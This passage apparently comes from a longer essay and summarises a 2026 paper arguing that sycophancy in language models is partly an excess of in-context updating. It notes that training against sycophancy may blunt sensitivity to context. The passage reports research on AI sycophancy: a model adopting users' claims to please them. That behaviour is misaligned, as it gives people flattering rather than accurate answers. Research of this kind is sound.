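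*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) disputes how much of sycophancy comes from trying to please anyone. Models also adopt claims that the prompt attributes to someone other than the user, and when an apparently reliable source contradicts the user, they side with the source more often. On this view, sycophancy is partly an excess of a useful tendency to revise answers in light of new information. Training that suppresses it could therefore make a model less responsive to context in general, including cues that Mara is hurt.
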